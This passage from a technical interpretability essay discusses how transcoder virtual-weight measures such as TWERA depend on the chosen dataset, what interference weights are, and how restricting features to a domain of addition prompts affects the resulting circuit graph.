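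For features that depend on context, the same researchers use CircuitLens, which does use a dataset and gives different results depending on the data chosen. Across ten layers of Gemma, the average clarity of its basic version was 0.40 with 24 million tokens. It rose to 0.60 when they used 2.3 billion tokens and drew examples from each feature's strongest activations. They changed both the sampling and the amount of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

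### Why a description of behaviour needs a distribution

A good reply to the objection is that an account of what the model does has to specify the inputs, even though a list of what the weights permit doesn't depend on any text. Every measure that could serve as a standard for TWERA also depends on text. Loss, effectiveness and helpfulness are all averages over it.

Whether a weight counts as interference also depends on the text. In a corpus where "utions" often followed "IN", the harmful weight between them would instead reduce the loss. No method that uses only the parameters could distinguish the two cases, and WeightLens's assumption that outliers are meaningful would not help with a weight this large.

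Researchers who use TWERA can also keep the raw weight. Ameisen and colleagues plot the two side by side, and a table could list $V_{ij}$, the co-activation statistic and the dataset name in separate columns. Someone using a different dataset could then replace the statistic and keep $V_{ij}$.

Accepting this reply means accepting that TWERA is not a weights-only measure, which is a problem only for someone who claims that it is. The result does depend on the choice of text. Text like the training data is the natural choice for explaining why the model learned a connection, because training adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on that data. To learn which connections matter in a deployed product, researchers would need text from its users.

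### Connections that ordinary text leaves unused

The reply is weaker when the inputs of interest are missing from the dataset, because interference weights are still real connections. On the original text, only T's other inputs keep it off when B fires. Text that activates B and weakens those other inputs could switch T on, as the new text does. A TWERA of zero therefore means that the connection is unused on the dataset, but it may still exist.

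Someone might look for such inputs deliberately. Interference weights may help cause adversarial examples, which would explain how a small, odd change to an input can activate a feature unrelated to the input's content. Olah and colleagues do not test this hypothesis in their toy networks.

They do discuss whether safety research can ignore these weights. They tentatively think it probably can for alignment, which concerns what the model is trying to do, since training does not reward a model for having interference weights. They say that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced of it. They also think it may determine whether a global analysis of a model's mechanisms is possible. If interference weights mattered for alignment, an analysis would have to include them, and in a large transcoder they vastly outnumber the useful weights.

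A search for weaknesses would look for connections with a large $V_{ij}$ and a TWERA near zero, which ranking by TWERA puts at the bottom of the list. This would produce far too many candidates, because a large transcoder has trillions of pairs of features and most never fire together in any practical sample. Many of the pairs may also be impossible to activate together. If B's concept always came with strong inhibition of T, no input could exploit the weight between them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* charts every channel that the weights permit, but such a chart can't show which channels an input could activate.

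### Restricting the domain instead

Ameisen and colleagues' other remedy for interference uses data to select features and leaves the weights unchanged. They used 10,000 addition prompts, covering every "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. In 18L, a cutoff of 10 active prompts per feature left 2,931 features, which are still connected by their raw virtual weights.

Most of the connections were interpretable. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup table features then feed into features that represent properties of the sum, such as its last digit being 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

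Ameisen and colleagues call these weights "data-independent". Their values are, but the addition prompts determine which features appear in the graph and therefore which weights a reader sees. The 2,931 features form at most about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about fifty trillion for the full transcoder. Limiting the graph to these features removes nearly all the chance connections and keeps every direct connection between features that are regularly active on sums.

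The prompts cover all the sums in this range, so the selection has no sampling error for sums in this format. The prompts don't cover sums in ordinary prose or larger numbers.

The rule selects features individually. A feature that fires only when the first number ends in 3 and another that fires only when it ends in 7 would each be active on 1,000 prompts but never on the same one, so a large stray weight between them would stay in the graph. In the running example, a minimum of ten active tokens would keep T and all five of its sources, and B's unused weight of 2.0 would again be the largest positive weight. The rule would also keep E's weight of −2.0, which ERA and TWERA set to zero even though E silences T.

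The cutoff makes the graph change abruptly. A feature active on nine prompts is left out, and a tenth prompt adds it with all its weights at full strength, while an average such as ERA would change only slightly. But graphs for different domains are easy to combine. Adding the subtraction features to the addition graph would bring in new connections without changing the existing weights, whereas adding subtraction prompts to a dataset could change the TWERA of every connection into a feature that fires on them.
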